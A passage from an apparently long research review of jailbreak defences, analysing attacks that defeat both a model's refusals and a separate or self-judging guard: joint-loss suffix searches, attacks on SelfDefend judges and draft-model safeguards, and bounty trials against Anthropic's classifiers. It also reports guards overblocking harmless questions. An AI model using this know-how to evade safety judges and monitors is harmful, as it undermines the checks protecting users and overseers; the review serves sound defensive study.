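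The prediction does not cover attackers who also optimize their prompts to fool the judge. Even if none of the ordinary jailbreaks tested gets past the judge, prompts that defeat both refusal and the judge may not exist, or there may be many that are easy to find once someone looks.

This problem had already appeared in research on image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied ten methods for detecting images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Many of the methods failed even against attackers who knew nothing about the detector. When Carlini and Wagner wrote an attack objective for each detector, they defeated all ten. The detectors had relied on properties that researchers believed every such image must have, and the new attacks produced images without those properties.

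Xin and colleagues include one small experiment of this kind with language models, again using TAP on Mistral with OpenAI's filter. TAP normally stops searching when GPT-4 gives the target's answer a 10, but they modified it so that the answer must also pass the filter. This change raised the success rate with the filter in place from 28% to 88%, compared with 98% without the filter. The average number of search rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4. Brown and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they trained suffixes against a screening model as well as the target.

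Part of the increase arises because the modified version keeps trying when the filter blocks an answer, whereas ordinary TAP stops as soon as the target complies. An attacker who could see which answers were blocked would also keep trying. Xin and colleagues note that the filter still made attacks require more resources and stopped some of them. They did not repeat the experiment with Llama Guard or o3, both of which caught far more of the ordinary TAP attempts than OpenAI's filter did.

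## Attacking refusal and self-judgment with one prompt

In July 2024, Brown and colleagues published the clearest direct test so far of whether a single prompt can defeat both a model's refusal and its own judgment. They mainly tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2, which date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models. Both are open-weight, so the researchers could tune suffixes directly against the judge. They also reported compliance, joint success and the judge's accuracy for the same prompts, which few studies do.

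### Self-judgment against ordinary suffixes

The experiment used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones. GPT-4 wrote over 200 candidates for the harmless set, on subjects such as drawing a portrait or changing a car's motor oil, and the researchers picked 100 by hand. They then tuned a suffix to keep each target model from refusing.

The judge was either a second copy of the target or a different model, and it saw the request, the answer or both. An attempt counted as a success if the judge passed it and the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. This standard probably overstates how much help an attacker would get.

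Without a suffix, Vicuna complied with 4% of the harmful requests and Llama 2 with none. The suffixes raised these rates to 95% and 45%, but almost no attempts succeeded once each model also judged its own conversations:

| Target and judge | No judge | Judge sees request | Judge sees answer | Judge sees both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 95% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 | 45% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

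Larger judges were not clearly better. When Mistral-7B was the target and the judge was given only the answer, 15% of attempts got past GPT-4 but only 4% got past the much smaller Llama 3.

Brown and colleagues conclude from results like these that adversarial suffixes "do not compromise the same model's ability to classify input as harmful". But the suffixes had so far targeted only refusal. They also assume that the judges flagged the prompts for their harmful content.

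### Harm or suffix?

As in the filter tests described earlier, a judge might flag these prompts only because they look strange. The researchers checked this by adding suffixes to the harmless requests. The table shows how often each judge flagged each kind of request. The figures for harmful requests are derived from the F1 scores, a combined measure of accuracy, in the paper's appendix. The "untuned" suffix is the meaningless text the search starts from, and the "tuned" suffix is the one that defeats Vicuna's refusal.

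| Judge | Harmful, no suffix | Harmful, tuned suffix | Harmless, no suffix | Harmless, untuned suffix | Harmless, tuned suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 100% | 2% | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 68% |

Without a suffix, all four models separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. With a tuned suffix attached, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna flagged every request, so their verdicts no longer showed which ones were harmful. GPT-4 still flagged harmful requests more often than harmless ones, which suggests it responded partly to the harm and partly to the suffix.

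Vicuna reacted to almost any strange suffix. Llama 3 and GPT-4 did not react to the untuned suffix, so something more specific in the tuned one must have triggered their reaction. They may have treated it as an attempt at manipulation.

A judge that flags a request for a coffee recipe because of its suffix has detected an attack rather than harm, so we can't conclude from the zeros in the first table that Vicuna or Llama 2 recognized the harm in a request despite the suffix. Blocking such prompts may still be good policy. Brown and colleagues say it is unclear what a system should do with them, because the same suffix would produce a harmful answer if attached to a different request.

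Part of the suffix check is hard to reconcile with the other results. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 69% of the harmless requests with a tuned suffix, and Microsoft's Azure filter flagged all of them. Yet the F1 scores imply that OpenAI's filter flagged only 7% of the harmful requests with a suffix tuned on Vicuna, and Azure's only 3%. A filter that flags so many harmless requests with a suffix should also flag many harmful ones, so one set of figures may be wrong.

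There is a little independent evidence for the same conclusion about the general-purpose models. *Bergeron* (Pisano, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used a second model to check a first model's prompts and answers. The tests included seven harmful prompts with published attack suffixes and seven harmless prompts with suffixes of the same kind. All four judges flagged every harmful prompt, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also flagged all seven harmless ones, GPT-4 flagged five and Mistral flagged three.

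Pisano and colleagues' harmless prompts imitated 15 kinds of attack. Across all 96 prompts, GPT-4 flagged 22%, GPT-3.5 21% and Mistral 7%, so these models flagged suffixes more often than most other disguises. Llama 2's result means little, because it flagged 85% of the harmless prompts and 95% of ordinary exam questions. Pisano and colleagues also asked the judge whether the text was adversarial, and flagging a suffix is arguably correct for that question.

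A filter that doesn't assess harm can stop many of the same attacks. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested one that measures only perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. On the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, it let through 4% of prompts with gradient-searched suffixes and cut those attacks' success rate from 89% to 3%. It let through every prompt from the five other attacks they tried, which produce more natural text. It also let through 62% of the suffix prompts in their tests on Llama 3, so some suffixes are less conspicuous.

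In the same study, Vicuna rated the harmfulness of its own prompts on a ten-point scale. It flagged every prompt with a gradient-searched suffix but passed 55% of the hand-written jailbreaks. Vicuna may have been responding mainly to the gibberish in the suffixes, although the hand-written jailbreaks may also have disguised the harm better.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) presents a detector that finds suffixes from shifts in how predictable the text is, and recommends pairing it with a separate classifier that judges the meaning. A test of self-judgment could separate detecting a suffix from judging meaning by attaching random suffixes as well as tuned ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses this control for refusal. It tests each harmful request with no suffix, with a tuned suffix and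 with a random suffix of the same length, and finds that only the tuned suffix suppresses the model's internal signal for refusal.

### One objective for two aims

Brown and colleagues next gave the attacker knowledge of the judge. In one version of the attack, the search lowers a weighted sum of two losses:

L = αL_G + βL_E

A loss is a number that falls as the output the attacker wants becomes more likely. L_G is the loss for the target, or "generator", and is low when the target is likely to comply. L_E is the loss for the judge, or "evaluator", and is low when the judge is likely to answer "safe". The positive weights α and β set how much each loss counts.

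Losses of this kind are usually negative logarithms of probabilities. Let p_G be the probability of the wanted answer and p_E the probability of the wanted verdict. With both weights equal to 1, the sum for a single request is

−log p_G − log p_E = −log(p_G × p_E)

Lowering the sum therefore raises the product of the two probabilities, and the product is high only if both are.

Because both terms depend on the same suffix, a change that lowers one can raise the other. Suppose that replacing a word lowers L_E by 0.6 but raises L_G by 0.3. With equal weights, the sum falls by 0.3, so the search keeps the new word even though the target is now less likely to comply. Unless one suffix is best for both aims, the suffix with the lowest sum will do worse on at least one of them than some other suffix would. For example, words that push the target to start on a harmful task may leave the task easy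 for the judge to recognize, while words that make the request look innocent may distract the target from the task.

The sum also doesn't measure whether both aims succeed on the same request, which joint success requires. Each suffix has to work on many requests, so the search adds up the losses over all of them, giving α times the sum of the L_G values plus β times the sum of the L_E values. This total stays the same whether the judge passes the requests that the target answers or entirely different ones.

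### Three ways of combining the aims

The researchers compared the weighted sum with two other approaches. One used a suffix with a separate part for each aim, and the other alternated between the two aims. The table gives the results when the judge received only the request. Because every request in this test was harmful, the judge's accuracy equals the share of requests it flagged.

| Attack | Vicuna complies | Vicuna flags | Joint success | Llama 2 complies | Llama 2 flags | Joint success |
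|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part suffix | 61% | 5% | 59% | 16% | 37% | 14% |
| Alternating aims | 40% | 46% | 18% | 10% | 17% | 4% |
| Weighted sum | 81% | 31% | 57% | 27% | 0% | 27% |

The weighted sum was the most effective attack on Llama 2. On Vicuna, the two-part suffix did just as well, though Brown and colleagues call the weighted sum the most effective attack in this setting. The suffix fooled the judge on 95% of Vicuna requests, but compliance was much lower, whereas the weighted sum kept compliance high and fooled the judge less often.

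Alternating between the two aims worked worst on both models, partly because the models often failed as judge and as target on different requests. Llama 2 passed 83% of the prompts as judge and complied with 10% as target. If these failures had been independent, about 8% of attempts would have succeeded, but only 4% did.

Chance may explain some of the differences between attacks. In a separate check with Llama 2 as both target and judge, the researchers joined three pairs of finished suffixes without further tuning. Compliance was 66%, 51% and 32%, and joint success was 44%, 35% and 20%. Joint success therefore varied by more than 20 percentage points among pairs made in the same way. If each result in the table comes from a single suffix, as seems likely, another run could rank the attacks differently.

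### A weaker attack or a successful judge?

Under the weighted sum, joint success was well below the original attack success rates of 95% and 45%. Part of the fall comes from dilution, meaning that the suffix became worse at producing compliance because it also had to satisfy the judge. The rest comes from detection, meaning that the target complied and the judge flagged the prompt. If a₀ is the compliance rate under the refusal-only attack, a₁ the rate under the joint attack and j the joint success rate, then

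a₀ − j = (a₀ − a₁) + (a₁ − j)

The first bracket is dilution and the second is detection.

| | a₀ | a₁ | j | Lost to dilution | Lost to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 95% | 81% | 57% | 14 points | 24 points |
| Llama 2 | 45% | 27% | 27% | 18 points | 0 points |

The rates reported for Vicuna determine all four combinations of refusal and self-judgment, so the earlier bounds on joint success are not needed. Of 100 attempts, Vicuna complied with 57 without flagging them, complied with 24 but flagged them, refused 12 without flagging them, and both refused and flagged 7. The judge alone therefore stopped 24 of the 43 attacks that failed. It missed 70% of the attempts Vicuna complied with and 63% of those it refused, so the two defences failed almost independently, even though the same model supplied both.

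When the suffix targeted both refusal and self-judgment, Llama 2 flagged none of the 100 harmful requests, including the 73 it refused to carry out. Models usually flag more requests than they refuse. Llama 2 had flagged all 100 when they carried no suffix or one that targeted only refusal.

The judge caught only 2 of every 100 attempts with the two-part suffix on either model. Dilution accounted for the rest of the drop in attack success, which was 34 points on Vicuna and 29 on Llama 2.

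Dilution is still a benefit of having a judge, because an attacker who didn't have to fool one would have used the stronger suffix. But it doesn't show that the judge recognizes harm, since any second requirement on the suffix could have the same effect. Dilution may also shrink if attackers find better ways to search. It doesn't seem inevitable, because with two of the three joined pairs, Llama 2 complied more than 45% of the time, its rate under the refusal-only attack. The original suffix was evidently not the best available, so the 18 points attributed to dilution are only a rough estimate.

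*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) finds a related problem in determining how much of a measured benefit comes from a guardrail. The benefit was statistically significant in either three of four test conditions or none, depending only on which text filled a slot inside the defence. The attack, prompts, judge and the rest of the defence stayed the same.

### Which model was the target?

The Llama 2 figures measure self-judgment only if Llama 2 was both the target and the judge, which the paper does not state for the weighted sum. Its section on two-part suffixes lists Vicuna as the target. The appendix lists Llama 2 in both roles only for the three joined pairs.

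Llama 2 was probably the target for the weighted sum too. Brown and colleagues write that this attack succeeded about half as often as the refusal-only attack on both Llama 2 and Vicuna. The joint success rate of 27% is 60% of Llama 2's original 45%, just as 57% is 60% of Vicuna's 95%, whereas 27% is less than a third of Vicuna's original rate.

If the target was Vicuna, the result still shows that a suffix can make Llama 2, acting as a judge, pass every harmful request. But the attack would then be on a separate judge, and the loss to dilution would be 68 points instead of 18.

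### Showing the judge the answer

Vicuna was easier to attack when it judged the answer than when it judged the request, even though an attacker controls the answer only indirectly. When the researchers used an attack designed to reach the judge through the target's answer, Vicuna complied with 67% of the requests and, as judge, rated all of those answers harmless. The joint success rate was therefore 67%, higher than when the judge saw only the request. Llama 2 complied with 23% of the requests, and the joint success rate was 21%. The same answer judges had let through at most 1% when the suffixes targeted only refusal.

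Judging the request and the answer together was more robust. Under the same attack, Vicuna complied with 80% of requests, but the attack both gained compliance and fooled the self-judgment on 21% of requests. For Llama 2, the figures were 48% and 6%. Brown and colleagues describe this attack as "quite finicky in practice", so a more reliable version might succeed more often.

The suffix attacks also had some success when the judge saw both texts. The weighted-sum attack reached a joint success rate of 21% on Vicuna and 15% on Llama 2. A two-part suffix reached 49% on Vicuna, and one pair of suffixes joined without further tuning reached 37% on Llama 2. Showing the judge both texts helped much more against some attacks than others.

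GPT-4 was harder to fool. With Vicuna as the target and GPT-4 judging both texts, the weighted sum succeeded on 10% of requests. The refusal-only suffix had already succeeded on 7% in the same setting, and a difference of three requests in 100 could easily be chance, although the researchers describe the result as a rise from 0%. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged none of the same jailbroken exchanges, which made up 43% of attempts. Fooling a judge from another developer is a different problem, because the attacker may not have its parameters.

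### Is self-judgment the stronger defence?

Brown and colleagues claim that self-evaluation "is a stronger defense" than the target's own refusal mechanisms. Their evidence is that fewer attacks succeeded against the target and judge together than against the target alone. But adding a judge cannot raise the success rate on any given set of attempts, so the comparison does not show which defence is stronger.

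A more direct comparison looks at how many attempts each defence stopped under the same joint attack. When the judge saw only the request, refusal stopped more than self-judgment in five of the six cases:

| Attack | Vicuna refuses | Vicuna flags | Llama 2 refuses | Llama 2 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part suffix | 39% | 5% | 84% | 37% |
| Alternating aims | 60% | 46% | 90% | 17% |
| Weighted sum | 19% | 31% | 73% | 0% |

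This result depends on how the search divides its effort, so it doesn't settle the question in favour of refusal either. When the search put all its effort into refusal, Vicuna refused 5% of the requests and flagged all of them. When the researchers alternated between the two aims, they found the judge "significantly easier to attack" than the target. Its failure rate quickly reached about 25% during the search and then levelled off. These observations fit poorly with the claim that self-judgment is the stronger defence, though they come from a single method.

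The researchers also note that even in the worst case, fewer attacks succeeded against the defended model than against the undefended one. The margin was large for Vicuna but could be tiny for Llama 2, where the most successful of the three joined pairs worked on 44% of requests, compared with 45% for the original attack without a judge. The same pair made Llama 2 comply with 66% of requests, so a fairer undefended rate would be at least that high, and on that basis the judge stopped a third of the successful jailbreaks.

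The researchers also didn't look for the best attack they could find. They write in their limitations section that their attacks are "not the strongest possible attacks against this defense" and serve as baseline demonstrations. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the joint success rates minimum estimates of what a determined attacker could achieve on these models. They can't support the paper's conclusion that self-evaluation is the strongest current defence "even when attacked".

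The paper assumes an attacker who can only query the system, but the suffix search needs the gradients of the models it attacks. An attacker without the parameters would have to search on another model and hope the suffix transfers, or use a method that needs only queries. Most of the results therefore describe an attacker who has a copy of both the target and the judge. This is realistic when an open-weight model judges itself, because one download supplies both.

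### Newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of this experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* tests many attacks on model judges, but it does not assume an attacker with full knowledge of the deployed defence, and it leaves attacks designed around a known defence to future work.

*SelfGrader* is the closest recent test, since its judge is by default the same model as the target. The model grades a prompt on a numerical scale, once for harmfulness and once for harmlessness, using instructions that include graded example questions. The system then combines the probabilities the model assigns to each possible grade, so the verdict doesn't depend on a single word.

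Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their adaptive tests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, released in 2024. One attack searched for suffixes that made the guard allow the prompt. None of the suffixes got past self-judgment, while 47% got past Llama Guard and 6% succeeded against both Llama Guard and the target. They also used attacks that rewrite the prompt in response to feedback from the target and the guard. Average success against self-judgment was about 40 percentage points lower than against Llama Guard.

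Self-judgment performed much better here than in the results of Brown and colleagues. The design of the judge may partly explain the difference. When the researchers removed the graded examples, the share of ordinary jailbreaks that Llama 3 let through rose from 2.5% to 70%. An attacker might also find it harder to shift two sets of grades than a single "safe" or "unsafe" verdict.

The suffix is still a confound, however. The system flagged only about 2% of harmless prompts on average, but those were ordinary instructions, mathematics and programming problems, and innocent questions that sound risky. None of them had an attack suffix, so the test cannot show whether the judge would flag a harmless request that had one.

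The study tested its only 2026 model, Qwen3.5-9B, against standard attacks but not adaptive ones. The model flagged every attack prompt when used as a judge. Even without a guard, it complied with at most 0.33% of the prompts from any attack, so there were almost no successful jailbreaks for the judge to catch. The suffix prompts may also have been poorly suited to Qwen3.5. Filters that read only the prompt flagged the same share of them as in the Llama 3 tests, which suggests that the researchers reused the Llama 3 suffixes instead of searching for new ones.

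## When a different model does the judging

When a model judges the prompts it receives, an attacker with a copy of the target also has a copy of the judge. A separate guard model removes this advantage because its parameters differ from the target's, so the target's gradients no longer show how a change to the prompt would affect the verdict. Its training usually differs too, since developers train guards to classify text and often include jailbreaks among the examples. The guard may also tokenize text differently, which hinders some searches for adversarial prompts.

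A guard can still miss the same attacks as the target, because many guards are built from the same model as the target or trained on similar data. Guards are also often smaller than the target to save computation, so they may fail to detect a meaning that the target can detect.

### Shared and independent failures

In the earlier formula j = a × c, the joint success rate j depends on c, the judge's miss rate among successful jailbreaks. Using a second model as the judge therefore helps only to the extent that it catches attacks that succeed against the target. A judge that flags 90% of attacks adds no protection if the target would have refused those same attacks anyway.

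*SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports enough results to check this on real attacks. In this system, a guard reads the prompt while the target model starts to answer, and the system withholds the answer if the guard finds harm. Wang, Wu and colleagues made two judges by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on GPT-4's analyses of about 39,000 harmful and harmless prompts. The "direct" judge picks out the harmful part of a prompt, and the "intent" judge summarizes what the user wants before giving a verdict.

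The table shows how the direct judge performed when the target was the chat version of Llama-2-7B. DrAttack breaks up a request and disguises its wording, and MultiJail consists of harmful requests in various languages. The "both" column appears to count attempts that got past both the target and the judge. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Attack | Llama 2 complies | Judge passes | Both | Expected if independent | Judge's miss rate when Llama 2 complies |
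|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrAttack | 88% | 36% | 31% | 32% | 35% |
| MultiJail | 14% | 74% | 10% | 11% | 71% |
| PAIR | 59% | 25% | 22% | 15% | 37% |
| TAP | 61% | 19% | 18% | 12% | 30% |

With DrAttack, the two models failed almost independently. The judge missed 31 of the 88 successful jailbreaks (35%) and 5 of the 12 unsuccessful ones (42%), so its overall miss rate of 36% is a good indication of how much protection the judge adds.

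With PAIR, Llama 2 and the judge tended to fail on the same attempts. The judge missed 22 of the 59 successful jailbreaks (37%) but only 3 of the 41 failed ones (7%), a gap that would rarely arise by chance in 100 attempts. The judge's overall miss rate was lower against PAIR than against DrAttack, but it was no lower among the attempts where Llama 2 complied.

PAIR's successful rewordings may be the ones that hide the harm best, while the failed ones stay explicit enough for either model to detect. Some successful rewordings may also have lost their harmful meaning, in which case the judge was right to pass them and 22% is too high. In the ReNeLLM tests described earlier, by contrast, filters missed a smaller share of the successful jailbreaks than of the failed ones.

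The MultiJail row shows how a weak judge can look good in a combined result. Only 10% of the requests got past the whole system, but Llama 2 had refused most of the requests by itself. The judge let 74% through, while Llama Guard 3 let through 38% of the same requests.

Adding another judge helps less if it shares the first one's mistakes. Wang and colleagues also ran both of their judges together and blocked a prompt if either flagged it. The direct judge had missed 25% of the PAIR prompts and the intent judge 24%. Together they missed 18%, but they would have missed only 6% if their mistakes had been independent. On TAP, the pair missed 14%, the same as the intent judge alone. Adding the direct judge also raised the false alarm rate on ordinary harmless prompts from 0.9% with the intent judge alone to 3.5%. The two judges come from the same base model and learned from the same prompts,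 so judges with less in common might do better.

### Attacks aimed at SelfDefend

Wang and colleagues got their most striking adaptive result by attacking the judges alone, using a gradient-based search and RLbreaker, which trains a program by reinforcement learning to find jailbreaks. For comparison, they attacked Llama Guard and LLM Self Defense, which Phute and colleagues proposed. The table gives the share of attacks that each judge let through.

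| Judge | Gradient search | RLbreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100% | 74% |
| LLM Self Defense | 99% | 82% |
| Direct judge | 8% | 0% |
| Intent judge | 9% | 0% |

The tuned judges clearly resisted these two searches better than the other judges did. But the test did not include the target, so none of these figures is a joint success rate.

The tuned judges' 0% miss rate also does not hold for every kind of attack. When Wang and colleagues used prompt injection, which tries to override the judge's instructions, 21% of attempts got past the direct judge and 17% got past the intent judge.

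In another test, a single prompt attacked both the target, again Llama 2, and the judge, so this test does measure joint success. LLM-Fuzzer is a program that mutates jailbreak templates.

| Judge | Attack | Llama 2 complies | Joint success | Judge's miss rate when Llama 2 complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Gradient search | 43% | 32% | 74% |
| Direct | RLbreaker | 100% | 15% | 15% |
| Direct | LLM-Fuzzer | 76% | 11% | 14% |
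| Intent | Gradient search | 47% | 4% | 9% |
| Intent | RLbreaker | 83% | 2% | 2% |
| Intent | LLM-Fuzzer | 76% | 1% | 1% |

Wang and colleagues report average joint success rates of 19.3% against the direct judge and 2.3% against the intent judge, and call the robustness encouraging. But the direct judge's average hides a serious weakness to gradient search. In their tests, Llama 2 complied with 57% of ordinary gradient-search prompts, and only 4% of all the prompts also passed the direct judge. When the search targeted the judge as well, compliance fell but joint success rose to 32%, and the judge missed about three quarters of the successful jailbreaks. The comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts may come from differently run searches.

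The direct judge's results are also hard to reconcile with each other. It passed only 8% of the prompts when the gradient search attacked it alone, but at least 32% when the search also had to fool Llama 2. An attack with one aim should do at least as well as an attack with two, so 8% can't be the most that attacking the judge alone could achieve. The gap may exist because the text aimed at Llama 2 also confused the judge, which is a modified Llama 2, or because the search's results vary a lot from run to run.

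The intent judge's low rates need caution for a different reason. Ordinary gradient-search prompts got past both Llama 2 and the intent judge 9% of the time, compared with 4% for prompts that also targeted the judge, and an attacker would use whichever worked better. The search that targeted the judge tried to make it name the harmful goal and then deny that the request was harmful, which is hard to do. The 4% may therefore reflect a poorly chosen optimization target as well as a robust judge.

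Wang and colleagues think their judges are harder to fool because the judges look for harm before giving a verdict, while Llama Guard gives its verdict first and explains it afterwards. The intent judge's results fit this idea. But the tuned judges were also trained on different data, so the order may be only part of the reason.

They also let PAIR, TAP and LLM-Fuzzer search against the complete system, with four targets. PAIR and TAP got past the target and a tuned judge on 15% to 27% of requests, and LLM-Fuzzer on at most 17%. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, PAIR and TAP succeeded on 21% to 32%. Searching against the complete system helped the attacker only in some cases. PAIR's success against the direct judge rose from 12% to 27% when Mistral-7B was the target, but went from 22% to 21% when the target was Llama 2. The rise was far larger when Xin and colleagues made TAP take OpenAI's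 filter into account. The filter may have been easier to fool, or their search may have run longer.

### A guard that relies on shared failure

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) uses failures shared between models, which usually weaken a guard, to detect attacks. Before a prompt reaches the target model, a very small "draft" model writes 20 answers to it. Llama Guard 2 then checks the prompt with each answer, and the system blocks the prompt if Llama Guard 2 flags more than 15% of these pairs. The system also treats a refusal by the draft model as a sign of harm. The idea is that a jailbreak made for a large model will often produce at least some harmful answers from a small one, whereas an ordinary request almost never will.

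The three target models had between 14 and 72 billion parameters, and the draft models had about 130 million. Jailbreaks from a gradient-based search often worked on the draft models too, with transfer rates of up to 88%. Jailbreaks from AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts by mutating and recombining them, mostly transferred less than 20% of the time.

The safeguard's benefit followed the same pattern. Compared with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt, it reduced missed attacks by an average of 57% for the gradient-based search but only about 8% for AutoDAN. Compared with Llama Guard 2 reading the target's own answer, the average reduction was 17%, with a standard deviation of 45%, so the safeguard probably did worse in some tests. It wrongly blocked about 2% of harmless prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2, but the harmless prompts were ordinary questions and tasks with no jailbreak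 wording.

Cai and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the guard lets the prompt through, whether or not the target complies. Their prompts include intermediate versions from each search, some of which may not have worked on the target. The results are therefore miss rates for the guard, and they don't show how often a prompt both gets past the guard and makes the target comply.

An adaptive attack on this system has to meet two conditions. The prompt must make the target give a harmful answer, and it must not make the draft model do so. Cai and colleagues express this as a loss for the attacker to minimize:

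L = −log p_target + λ log p_draft

Here p_target and p_draft are the probabilities that the target and draft models produce the same chosen harmful text, and the positive weight λ sets how much the draft model counts. Brown and colleagues' attacker wanted both models to give a particular output, but this attacker wants them to behave differently. If λ is 1, the loss equals −log(p_target / p_draft), so the search tries to maximize that ratio.

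A large ratio doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Suppose that with one prompt, the target has a 0.9 probability of producing the harmful text and the draft model has a 0.09 probability, a ratio of 10. With another prompt, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0001, a ratio of 100. The search would prefer the second prompt, although the target would almost never produce the harmful text. The loss also leaves out Llama Guard 2, which judges each draft.

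Cai and colleagues argue that the attack is difficult when the target and draft models have different vocabularies. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the target treats a word as one token and the draft model splits it into three, the two models' gradients do not correspond token for token. The attacker would have to find models with the same vocabulary or use only the tokens they share, which leaves fewer replacements to choose from.

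They argue this point but don't report running the attack. They note that the safeguard worked with draft models whose vocabularies differ from the targets'. But that result comes from jailbreaks designed to fool only the target, so it can't show that an adaptive attack would fail.

The vocabulary argument also applies mainly to searches that use gradients. A method that rewrites whole prompts can test each version on both models, even if they tokenize text differently. AutoDAN's low transfer rates suggest that many of its prompts meet the second condition without being optimized for it.

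### Attackers without access to the guard

A company that runs a commercial system can keep the parameters of both the target and the guard secret. Attackers then can't search directly with the models' gradients, but attacks have still succeeded in research. *PRP* (2024) reports defeating guarded models, in some cases without access to the guard. *STACK*, presented at the AI conference AAAI, reports successful attacks on systems with guards on both the request and the answer.

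### Tests of deployed guards

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published several tests in which people tried to win money by defeating its guards, called constitutional classifiers. These are language models fine-tuned on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content. They cover a few dangerous subjects, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first of these tests in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The judges were prototype guards fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions with even half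 the detail that an unrestricted model gave, but nine showed that much detail on more than six questions.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, which would make it unusable. The test therefore shows how well a very strict judge resists attack, but not how well one lenient enough to use would.

Sharma and colleagues later replayed a tenth of the participants' queries with different parts of the defence switched on. Claude gave harmful answers to about 14% with no guard, 2% with a guard on the prompt, and 0.5% with guards on both the prompt and the answer. Together, the two guards missed about 4% of the queries that got past Claude's refusals.

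The participants knew about the guards and were trying to beat them, so the miss rate comes from attacks adapted to the defence. Even a version of Claude with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of the same queries, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to participants changing the meaning of the questions to get past the guards. Many of the most successful reports instead exploited the scoring, for example with very long answers that earned points by including a lot of material.

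An updated version used smaller guards and produced far fewer false alarms. It raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

People did break a guarded system in a later public trial. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a demonstration version. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline.

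The demonstration favoured the attackers in some ways. They could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the guards unchanged, whereas a company can update its guards once it notices an attack. Still, the trial took only a week and no more effort than the earlier test, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later guard systems, all by Anthropic. It counts a vulnerability as high-risk if one attack gets more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table gives the compute each system uses relative to the oldest one and the share of real traffic it refused.

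| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One guard reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap guard first, stronger guard if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and well established. The production version uses a low-compute detector that reads Claude's hidden states, and uses a separate guard model for only about 5.5% of the traffic, so a different model does only part of the judging.

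The improvement in robustness is less certain. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts gives a rate of 0.005 per thousand, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028, which is above the 0.019 measured for the oldest system. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the rewards and questions changed between some of the tests.

The paper's comparison of false alarms is also generous to the production version. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the earlier paper. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, and the drop from that rate is much smaller. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so these figures are upper limits on false alarms in ordinary use. The rate among harmless scientific questions could be much higher.

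Participants found no universal jailbreak for the last two systems in the table. However, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two guards in sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort. The result for the production version is based on an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared how their judges ranked about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. Two separate guard models agreed with each other more than a guard model agreed with a detector that reads Claude's hidden states. Combining the detector with a guard stopped more attacks than combining the two guards. Judges that work in different ways may therefore share fewer failures than two models of the same kind, even when they learn from similar data. But agreement in ranking also includes cases that both judges get right, and nobody had designed these attacks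 to fool the detector and the guard together.

A strict guard can react to harmless questions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safety filters that were probably stricter than those of any other leading model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. When the publication's reporter asked "What is protein?", the system switched to a less capable model, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

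Despite the filters, Amazon researchers reported a possible jailbreak in Fable 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. The US Department of Commerce then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, days after the release. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, but objected that the jailbreak was narrow and said that no developer can currently offer perfect resistance.

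Both models were back by the start of July. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers one technique Anthropic already knew about, and attackers can change their technique once a classifier blocks it.

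## Harm recognition read from a model's internal states

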